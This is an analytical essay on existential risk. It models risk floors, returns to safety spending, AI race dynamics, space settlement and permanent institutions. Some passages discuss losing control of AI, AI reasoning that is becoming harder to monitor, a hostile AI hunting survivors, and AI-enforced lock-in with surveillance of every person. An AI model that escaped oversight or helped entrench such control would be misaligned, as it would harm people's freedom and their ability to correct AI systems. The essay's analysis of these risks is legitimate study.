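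Nobody can veto the work of real inventors. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. In the real world, thousands of people draw at once, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that are expensive to refine. If a few household ingredients had been enough, the discovery might have ended civilisation, and nobody could have known that beforehand.

As with yearly hazards, permanent survival is possible only if the risks of all future inventions have a finite sum. The sum is finite if invention stops or if the urn contains a limited number of balls. If invention never stops, the risk of each new invention has to fall fast enough to keep the sum finite. The table starts from a 1% risk for the first invention.

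| Risk of the k-th invention | Chance of surviving 100 inventions | 10,000 inventions | 1 million inventions | Sum finite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 | No |
| 1% / √k | 83% | 14% | practically 0 | No |
| 1% / k | 95% | 91% | 87% | No |
| 1% / k² | 98% | 98% | 98% | Yes |

In the third row, catastrophe is certain in the long run, but the probability of survival stays above 50% until the number of inventions has about thirty digits. Falling risk can therefore be nearly as good as risk with a finite sum over any future that people could plan for.

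The cost of staying on the fourth row depends on the returns to safety spending. If each unit of spending halves the risk of an invention, the thousandth invention needs about 20 units and the millionth about 40. If spending z only divides the risk by 1 + z, the thousandth needs about a million units and the millionth about a trillion. If the risk of each invention has a floor, no amount of spending can make the sum of the risks finite.

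Inventions can also add state risk, because they remain in the world once made. If every century brings one new technology that adds a permanent risk floor of 0.1% a century, the total floor rises to 1% a century after ten centuries and 10% after a hundred. The chance of an existential catastrophe would reach 50% after about 37 centuries, compared with nearly 700 for a single floor of 0.1%.

### Dangers that nobody has identified

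In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen man-made dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, about the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would last about 30 centuries on average, even after eliminating every known risk. Nobody can fund a programme against a danger they have not identified, so this risk behaves like a floor for targeted spending.

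Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural dangers could plausibly be, including dangers scientists have never heard of, because those too have had many thousands of years to kill our ancestors. There is no comparable survival record for future technologies. A careful analyst in 1900 could have listed earthquakes and plagues but would have missed nuclear weapons.

Research into how new technologies could go wrong could lower the floor without targeting any particular danger, by helping scientists notice new dangers sooner. In a hypothetical case, one new danger appears each century and carries a risk of 1% a century until scientists notice it, which takes 20 years on average. Unnoticed dangers then contribute 0.2% a century, and halving the delay would halve that contribution. Such research would not help with an invention that causes the catastrophe as soon as somebody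 tries it.

### When the sources are not independent

Adding floors is correct only if the sources of risk are independent. Ord's estimates of man-made risk for the next century show how much independence could matter. He gives 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage.

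| How the dangers overlap | Total man-made risk |
|---|---|
| Never in the same future | 19% |
| Independent | 18% |
| As much as possible | 10% |

Ord's own estimate of the total is about 1 in 6. For risks of this size, assuming independence gives nearly the same result as simple addition, but strong overlap between the risks could nearly halve the total.

Chang describes a way to handle shared causes by counting a cause that triggers two dangers at once as a third danger, independent of the other two. Suppose that war accounts for 0.3 percentage points of each of the ten 0.5% risks per century, and that the same wars would set off all ten dangers together. Adding the ten figures counts those wars ten times. Counting them once gives a total of ten times 0.2% plus 0.3%, or 2.3% a century instead of 5%, and the average future lasts 43 centuries instead of 20.

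But a war might instead set off only one of the ten, depending on which weapons the two sides used. In that case the total risk is the full 5%, and war accounts for 3 points of it. Preventing war would cut the risk to 2% and lengthen the average future to 50 centuries, which no project aimed at a single weapon could do.

Banning one of those weapons might achieve almost nothing, since a government at war would turn to another. Keyfitz saw the same problem in medicine. If cancer and heart disease are both effects of ageing, curing one helps little, and ageing is the better target. He also expected people saved from cancer to be more vulnerable than average to other diseases, so his 3% estimate was an upper limit. A civilisation that narrowly escaped one catastrophe might also be more vulnerable to the next.

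Dependence between the risks also affects the argument that uncertainty favours a long future. Suppose each of the ten floors is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.05% a century. If one underlying condition, such as the quality of the world's institutions, determines all ten, there is an even chance that the total is only 0.5%, and the expected future is 110 centuries. If the ten floors are independent, the chance that all of them are low is about 1 in 1,000, and the expected future is 39 centuries. The total is low only if every floor is low, so someone who gives 5% or 10% credence to a very safe future has to believe either that the dangers are few or that something could make them all small together.

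### Defences that work against many dangers

The number of dangers matters less when one defence protects against several of them. Martin and Pindyck allow for this by counting disasters that a single policy would prevent as one disaster. In their two-disaster example, people should pay 35% of consumption to prevent one disaster but not another 35% to prevent the second. If a single payment of 35% prevented both, it would be by far the best option, because preventing both would be worth 60% of consumption to them.

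Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability is

P(starts) × P(becomes global, if it starts) × P(reaches everyone, if it becomes global).

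Halving any one of these numbers halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. Prevention also stops the many disasters that would kill millions of people without threatening extinction, a benefit the formula leaves out.

The later layers are the most likely to cover many dangers. Separate programmes would have to halve all ten risks of 0.5% to bring the total down to 2.5% a century. If all ten dangers had to overcome the same food stocks and refuges, halving the chance that these failed would achieve the same reduction, and it would also halve the risk from unforeseen dangers.

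However, the layers can fail together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw attention to risk factors, which are events or conditions that weaken the defences without threatening extinction themselves. War could be one. Suppose each of three layers fails 1 time in 10 in peacetime and 1 time in 2 during a great war, and the world is at war a tenth of the time. A danger then gets past all three layers 1 time in 1,000 in peace and 1 time in 8 in war, which averages 1.3%. Multiplying the three layers' average failure rates, 14% each, would give 0.27%, about a fifth of the true figure. War would account for 93% of the risk, although it occurs only 10% of the time.

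An estimate that ignores dependence can be too high or too low. Adding the separate risks overstates the total if a shared cause sets off several dangers at once. A shared cause can also weaken several defences against the same danger, and multiplying their average failure rates then understates the risk from that danger.

Refuges also do not protect against every danger. They could save some people from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but probably not from a hostile AI that looked for survivors, and they would not help against a permanent global tyranny. If refuges worked 9 times in 10 against eight of the ten dangers and never against the other two, total risk would fall from 5% to 1.4% a century, and the average future would lengthen from 20 centuries to 71. Even if refuges always worked against the eight, the other two would still leave a risk of 1% a century and an average future of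 100 centuries.

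## What is known about diminishing returns to safety spending

Almost all estimates so far of how much safety spending reduces risk assume the shape of the curve. Jones assumed that risk falls exponentially towards a floor, Aschenbrenner used a power law, and Martin and Pindyck let a society remove a danger completely for a fixed price. Asteroid surveys are an exception, because astronomers can estimate how many objects they have yet to find. For most other dangers the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from fields in which people survive their failures.

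### Problems of unknown difficulty

Much safety work is research, and nobody knows in advance how hard a research problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out what returns to expect from spending on problems of unknown difficulty. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D, measured in money or effort. Spending achieves nothing until it reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved.

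A funder may not know even the order of magnitude of D. Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for this kind of ignorance, which is that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability. The simplest way to pass the test is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

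ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose D lies somewhere between $10 million and $100 billion.

| Total spent | Chance of success by then | Chance that doubling the total succeeds, if nothing has worked yet |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 7.5% |
| $100 million | 25% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 15% |
| $10 billion | 75% | 30% |

Judged before the work starts, each doubling of total spending adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The last column rises because each failure rules out the easier possibilities. Even so, an extra million dollars raises the chance of success about 33 times less after $10 billion has been spent without success than after $100 million has.

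If solving the problem would remove a one-time risk of 10%, the expected risk falls by 0.75 percentage points with each doubling of spending and reaches zero at $100 billion. This is the logarithmic curve from the first section, but here it describes the funder's expectations. The actual risk stays at 10% until spending reaches D, then drops to zero.

The argument is least informative about the end of the curve, because that depends on the highest plausible difficulty. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. If the risk is 10% without a solution, and there is a 20% chance that no solution exists, the expected risk can't fall below 2%, however much anyone spends. Jones's φ, the removable share of the risk, can also stand for the chance that a solution exists.

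### Whole fields of research

Cotton-Barratt makes a similar argument about fields that contain many problems. He assumes that their difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. If a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, the three groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion respectively, but each brings the same benefit. Progress then grows with the logarithm of spending.

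The result changes little if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his simulations, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total spending doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

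As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. US approvals of new drugs follow the same pattern, though the lack of easy discoveries may be only part of the reason. Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones, where quadrupling resources doubles output. AI safety is a young field, so a logarithmic curve may understate what early money achieves. However, Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors, and Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well that count measures progress.

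Even with a steady flow of discoveries, how fast risk falls depends on how much each one reduces it. If each discovery removes a fixed number of percentage points, risk falls linearly with the logarithm of spending. If each removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, risk falls as a power law of spending. Cotton-Barratt uses this proportional assumption to explain why the cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles.

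Permanent survival is possible under the power law. Suppose every doubling of cumulative safety spending cuts the hazard by 20%, and cumulative spending grows by 2% a year. The hazard then falls by 0.64% a year. If it starts at 0.1% a year, the hazard summed over all time is about 0.16, which leaves an 86% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If annual spending instead stays constant, with the same returns, cumulative spending grows linearly and the hazard falls too slowly for its sum to stay finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

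Logarithmic returns are a guess for people who know very little about a problem, and a funder who knows more should not assume them. In early 2020, raising the budget for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody could develop and deliver billions of doses for that money. Cotton-Barratt also describes the opposite case, a problem with a known but slow solution, where success becomes certain once the budget covers that solution.

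A logarithmic trend also can't rule out a floor. The forum essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* makes a related point about the effort people put into thinking. Progress towards a fixed limit can look logarithmic over a long range. For example, let risk equal 50 + 50/(1 + z/100), where z is spending. As z doubles four times, from 25 to 400, risk falls by about 7, 8, 8 and 7 points. Risk never falls below 50 in this example, although extending the trend would eventually take it to zero.

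### What the safest industries achieved

In 2001 the safety researcher René Amalberti argued that the safest systems, such as scheduled airlines, stop improving once the chance of disaster reaches about 1 in 10 million per operation. In his view, more incident reporting, checks and rules help keep a system at that level but do little to make it safer. The Norwegian transport researcher Elvik asked why this might happen, using his country's railways as an example. Norway often goes a year without a passenger death on its planes, trains or ships. A system that safe may produce too little information to guide further improvement, or its managers may lose interest.

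Commercial aviation has enough records to test the claim. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has long estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will be killed on it, worldwide. In 2024 he and Jan Reig Torra extended his estimates to 2022.

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,330 |
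| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 130 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 73 |

Passengers' risk of death fell about 39-fold, or between 7% and 8% a year, and it has fallen fivefold since the decade in which Amalberti wrote. He counted disasters per operation and Barnett counts deaths per boarding, so the two scales don't match exactly, but flying plainly kept getting safer. The absolute gains did shrink. The death rate fell by about 1,500 per billion boardings between the first two decades, but by only about 55 between the last two periods.

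If the risk of flying has a floor, it is below 1 in 13.7 million. A floor at 1 in 20 million would still fit these figures. The figures also show how risk changed over time, not how it changed with spending. If airlines and regulators made the same effort every year, risk fell exponentially with their total effort. If their total effort grew by 4% a year, the same record fits a power law, with risk roughly proportional to the inverse square of total effort. A civilisation that spent the same amount on safety every year could survive permanently in either case, but in the long run its hazard would fall much more slowly under the power law.

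Existential risk also corresponds to the total number of air disasters in a year, not to the risk per flight. Passenger numbers grew about tenfold over this period, so yearly deaths fell only by a factor of about four. In the growth models too, a larger economy offsets part of the risk reduction from safety measures.

### Why countable accidents are a weak guide

After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage, and manufacturers fix the fault on every similar aircraft. Nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, so people would have to learn from smaller failures, which can mislead. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, review industries whose counts of minor incidents and injuries have levelled off. Large fatal accidents still sometimes surprise these industries, so a low count of small accidents is poor evidence about large ones.

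To be 95% confident that the yearly existential hazard is below 0.1%, people would need to observe about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Airlines carry around 12 million passengers a day, so they collect a comparable amount of evidence about a 1 in 13.7 million risk of death per passenger in less than four days. In practice a reliable rate takes years, because passengers die many at a time. If safety spending halved the world's existential hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, nobody could tell from the record that it had worked.

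Aviation's dangers have also stayed much the same since 1968, so engineers have had decades to reduce them. A new danger can undo that progress without showing up in the usual statistics. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated that COVID-19 caught on passenger planes killed about 4,800 people between March 2020 and the end of 2022, roughly as many as crashes would kill in 14 years at the recent accident rate.

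### Safety knowledge in models of AI

AI has no such record, so economists have had to assume a curve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety research as a stock of knowledge, K, that scales the whole hazard down:

δ = (h + j·v)·e^(−K).

The monthly hazard combines a state risk, h, with a step risk, j, for each unit of capability gained, and capability rises at speed v. Both risks halve whenever K, which grows with safety research, rises by 0.69. When a company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, K grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

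In Gan's model, each extra month removes the same proportion of the hazard, but extra spending on computing power has steeply diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. The table follows from these assumptions.

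| Share of computing power on safety | Hazard removed each month | Months needed to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 16 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 8 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 13% | 5 |
| 100% | 21% | 2.9 |

A company that moved all its computing power into safety would spend 20 times as much as normal and learn 2.7 times as fast.

The monthly yield and the baseline risk come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its worked example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything, and there is a 75% chance that humans lose control. The group judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues.

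The yield is calculated from those two judgments. A 75% risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% risk is 0.511. Waiting for a year adds 0.018, so the year's research has to cut the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 36% of its original value. Twelve equal monthly cuts of 8.3% do this. If the group had judged that the regime would cut the risk only to 60%, the same method would give a yield of about 3.6% a month, and a judgment of 20% would give 14.5%. The yield therefore restates the group's forecast, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

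Policy conclusions are sensitive to the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured. Gan considers a rule that caps the hazard at about 0.05 a month and allows a delay of at most a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk is 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. At the fitted yield, this takes 17 of the 30 available months even if all computing power goes to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fit implies, no policy can meet both limits.

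The equation has no floor, since enough knowledge brings the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. A small floor would change the result. The cap is about 1.7% of the final model's unprotected state risk, so if knowledge could never remove the last 2% of that risk, no amount of research would satisfy the rule.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, because an AI that surpasses top experts and remains under control could help to align its successors. At full speed, the state risk is still about 0.6 a month at that point. If a tenth of that risk persisted and normal safety research kept reducing it, half of the histories that survived the takeoff would still end in catastrophe. If all of it persisted, only about 1 in 1,000 would escape. Gan treats continuing danger as a separate case in the paper on allocating computing power.

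Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the sole author of four 2026 papers that use this equation and yield, including *Agreements Have a Clock*. The papers' agreement with one another therefore adds no independent support. He discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, helped derive and check the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the drafts under his direction, and that he checked all the output. The figures above follow from his formulas, so the inputs are the weaker part. He also reruns the scenario with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, because estimates from other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers are much lower than 75%.

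### Observations from 2026

Recent reports from AI companies give conflicting evidence about the yield of safety spending. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. If AI systems can do safety research themselves, the yield may rise as they improve, whereas Gan's baseline holds it constant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

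Knowing how many failures a developer fixed isn't enough to work out how much risk its spending removed. If all of a model's failures were equally dangerous, fixing ten would halve the risk if there were 20 and reduce it by 1% if there were 1,000. Developers can't count the failures they haven't found, and the ones they find first may be the least dangerous.

In September, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Developers read the steps a model writes before answering, partly to catch harmful plans before it acts on them. If this method works less well on stronger models, some of the safety knowledge gained from weaker ones is losing its value. In his baseline, Gan assumes that safety knowledge never loses value, though he relaxes this assumption in other calculations.

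If safety knowledge loses value over time, risk can have a floor even when research could, in principle, remove every danger. Suppose the stock of knowledge, K, shrinks by 5% a month. At normal effort, research adds 0.086 a month, so K levels off at 0.086/0.05, or 1.7, and the hazard never falls below 18% of its unprotected level. With all computing power on safety, K levels off at 4.7 and the hazard at 0.9% of its unprotected level, which for Gan's final model would still mean a 26% chance of catastrophe every year. Whether safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next may therefore matter more than how quickly researchers invent them.

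### Risk that remains because rivals underspend

Much of the risk from AI may remain because companies competing to be first choose to spend too little on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The first firm to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, wins a prize. When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

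Above a critical number of competitors, AI firms keep racing even though each expects to lose by it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. In a hypothetical example, five firms compete for a prize worth 10, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 100. If all five race, the risk is 5%, so each can expect 2 from the prize and a loss of 5, for a total of −3. A firm that drops out lowers the risk only to 4% and can expect −4, so all five race even though each would be better off if none did.

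In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces risk if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but it increases risk if there are more.

Faster progress in safety research may not stop a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while the level of capability that people can handle safely rises over time. Even if that level rises almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, racing at full speed remains a stable outcome because neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

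In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three racing companies finish the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Requiring each racing company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Most of the difference between racing and cooperating comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and much less from companies ignoring the danger they impose on others. But this result is partly built into the model, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed.

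In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their rival's last choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about companies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also slow firms down, because they may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

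The same firms with the same technology could remove the risk from underspending by choosing differently, so it is not a true floor. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest fewer competitors, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project as possible remedies. In their model, one firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. In his model, rivals slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves far less than a rule for all companies. Shulman objects that the growth model leaves out rivalry by assuming a single planner, and his objection concerns the same risk among countries.

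How far spending can reduce risk depends on who is spending. For a charity that can fund safety research but can't change the race, the racing risk acts as a floor. In Gan's scenario, extra research would lower the risk from 75% to about 54%, and the charity might conclude that no one could remove most of the danger, even though a government that could bind all three companies could remove nearly all of it.

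## Whether a civilisation could become permanently safe

An authority that could bind every rival would remove the remaining risk from rivalry, but only for as long as the authority lasted. Toby Ord argues that humanity should aim for what he calls existential security, in which existential risk is low and lasting safeguards keep it low. Keeping the risk low is harder than reducing it, because a world that is safe this century can become dangerous again in the next.

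Suppose a civilisation has a floor of m a century while its safeguards hold. Each century there is a chance λ that they break down, and a chance q that a breakdown ends in catastrophe before people repair them. The long-run hazard is then about

m + λ·q.

Safeguards that last 1,000 years on average have about a 10% chance of breaking down in any century. If one breakdown in ten is fatal, breakdowns add a risk of about 1% a century, however small m is. Cutting this to 0.01%, Ord's estimate of natural risk, would require safeguards that last 100,000 years on average, or much faster repairs.

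Wiser politics might help with both, but Thorstad doubts it would help enough. Some governments have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and many of these changes have increased concern about the climate. Existential security might require great sacrifices that mainly benefit people in the very distant future, and he suspects voters would reject a government much more patient than they are. He also finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today will have successors in millions of years.

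### Settlements on other planets

Carl Sagan, who introduced the idea of the time of perils, thought every civilisation that survives it has to settle space. The astronomer Milan Ćirković calls settlement the only viable prospect for long-term survival, and Elon Musk wants a colony on Mars for the same reason.

A civilisation with many settlements could last much longer than one with a single settlement, if the settlements fail independently. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 20% chance of dying out in any century. The chance that all ten die out in the same century is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If the survivors always resettle the empty places before the next century starts, the civilisation lasts about a billion years on average. Without resettlement, it lasts about 14 centuries on average, compared with 5 for a single settlement, so most of the added safety comes from resettlement.

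Each extra settlement divides the risk by five. If a civilisation added two settlements every time its age grew fivefold, its hazard would fall with the inverse square of time. The total hazard over all time would then be finite, and the civilisation could survive permanently, for as long as the universe could support life.

A small shared risk removes nearly all of this. In the table, each settlement still faces a total risk of 20% a century, but part of that risk comes from causes that destroy every settlement at once, such as a hostile AI, a war between planets or a weapon that spreads.

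| Settlements | No shared risk | 1 point of the 20% is shared | 10 points are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

With one point shared, ten settlements last about 100 centuries on average, and a thousand settlements would do no better.

Thorstad argues that the risks people worry about most are ones that settlements on different planets would share. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, and perhaps from climate change, but by Ord's estimates, removing all these risks would lower the total existential risk for the next century only from 16.7% to about 16.6%. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people who had built a pathogen deadly enough to kill everyone on Earth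 could probably send it to other planets. He seems too quick to dismiss the protection that settling space would give against accidental pandemics, since a voyage to Mars takes months and most infections would show themselves on the way, though the journey would protect much less against a deliberate attack.

Distance would protect settlements in different star systems better than settlements within one. If nothing travels faster than light, settlements many light years apart could have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading towards them. Thorstad accepts this but points out that settling many star systems would take many millennia. Space settlement could therefore lower the risk floor in the distant future without ending the present danger soon. Some writers he cites think it could increase the danger, for example by leading to military conflict.

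Distance also doesn't protect settlers from dangers they take with them. If every colony runs on the same AI system, a flaw in that system can destroy them all, even if nothing travels between them.

### How much control a low floor might need

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly destroys itself, unless it develops policing or global governance on an unprecedented scale. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* explains the hypothesis for general readers. Bostrom concludes, in a passage quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, that humanity has to close two gaps: states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world cannot reliably solve its gravest problems of cooperation.

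A rough calculation shows how hard permanent safety could be to achieve. Suppose a cheap weapon could destroy civilisation, and 1 person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, wants to use it. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of catastrophe is 55% a year. Reducing the risk to a floor of 0.01% a century would mean cutting that chance to about 1 in a million a year, so the police would have to stop all but 1 in 800,000 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

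The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But having fewer such people reduces the risk only in proportion to their number. If there were 8 instead of 80, the police would still have to stop all but 1 in 80,000 attempts. Making the weapon hard to build would help in the same way, and might intrude less on everyone else.

Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biological weapon appears that one malicious person could use to kill billions, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* stresses. He adds that the case for surveillance and global governance depends on how probable his vulnerable world hypothesis is. A press report reposted to a mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* describes one system he considers, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that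 transmits encrypted sound and video. At $140 each, the tags would cost less than 1% of world GDP. People would still have to watch the recordings and stay honest for as long as the danger lasted.

### AI as a keeper of institutions

Human institutions decay because leaders die, officials change their minds and rivals attack. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of these causes. They assume AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and they claim that very stable institutions would then be feasible, not that people will build them.

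The first step is to preserve the institution's purpose. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess how its founders would have judged a new case. An AI system that had learned the founders' aims in detail could answer such questions, and people could store it unchanged because digital data can be copied exactly.

The second step is error correction. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, and that a computer compares all the copies every year and restores the majority version. With three copies, the chance of losing the bit in a year is about 1 in 330,000. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. If the copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster, and machines running on nuclear power could keep working through an eruption that darkened the sky for years.

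A working system has to keep learning, and its goals might shift as it learns, so storing its values doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, it could run many copies of the original, brief each one differently and compare their judgments. If an argument kept causing disagreement, the institution could forbid its systems to think about it.

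The last step is enforcement. If AI systems do all the essential work, including the army's and the police's, no human supporters are left who could desert or mount a coup. The institution could even assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting at least as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year, slightly more than US GDP per head. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold in a typical decade. If that continued for two decades, watching one person would cost about $2,400 a year.

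Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could give up growth and new technology if they threatened it. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They consider the weakest step in their argument to be giving AI systems the intended goals and keeping those goals fixed. In the Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky had listed lock-in among the weak points of his own argument about AI because no thorough technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is such a report, but it can't settle the matter because the machines it discusses don't exist yet.

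### Entrenchment that builds on itself

A regime could become permanent by extending its hold on power in stages. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks decisions made before the technology for permanent control exists could start the process.

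Such a regime can last for ever only if each doubling of its time in power is safer than the last. If it has a 5% chance of losing power during every doubling, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 doublings, or about 10 million years. Its yearly risk then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is its time in power, but the regime is still certain to lose power eventually. If the 5% chance instead halves with each successive doubling, the regime has about a 90% chance of never losing power.

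Few historical examples suggest that a civilisation could become permanently safe. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill answers that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in a slot. Future rulers might not die, might be able to choose the values of their successors, and might face no new inventions once people had discovered everything useful.

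### How a stable order could fail

Rivals are the most immediate obstacle. The argument about enforcement applies to an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Finnveden and colleagues think getting the relevant powers to agree would be harder than paying for stability. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance is reasonably likely to become dominant after AGI arrives, because a small lead could quickly become decisive. If none does, two powers could sign a treaty and build AI armies to enforce it, but each would have to verify the goals of the other's machines, which would take advances in reading an AI system's internal workings.

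A world without a dominant power could also be stable if defence were much easier than attack, which MacAskill thinks may be true of star systems. Easier defence would help protect distant settlements from invasion, giving them some of the independence that the argument for settling space requires. It would also fix the division of resources as it was when settlement began, so whoever was strongest then might stay strongest indefinitely.

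Outside shocks seem less urgent. The models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best suggest that humanity won't meet an alien civilisation for billions of years. The other limits they list are running out of usable energy and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

Errors inside the system are more worrying, because copying preserves mistakes too. If a thousand judges are copied from one AI system that misunderstood its instructions, they will all vote for the same wrong answer, and resetting them will restore the misunderstanding. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity. A hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised, but only local damage where it is not. In the formula above, central control might make breakdowns rarer (a lower λ) but each one more deadly (a higher q).

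### When the safeguard is the catastrophe

A permanent regime with terrible values would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a strategy for removing the risk floor can carry a large step risk of its own. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be cruel. Their subjects might not resist, because the regime could design later citizens, human or artificial, to approve of it.

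The size of this step risk should affect when the step is taken. Suppose the world faces a risk floor of 1% a century and could remove it by setting up a permanent order now, with a 20% chance that the order turns out to be a disaster. A century of debate would lower that chance to 15%. Acting now gives an 80% chance of a good long future, while waiting gives 0.99 × 0.85, or 84%. If the present risk were 20% a century, waiting would give only 68%. People who think the present is very dangerous therefore have a reason to accept a hasty permanent order, and anyone who wanted such an order for other reasons could gain by exaggerating the danger. If the bad order would be worse than extinction, the case for waiting is stronger.

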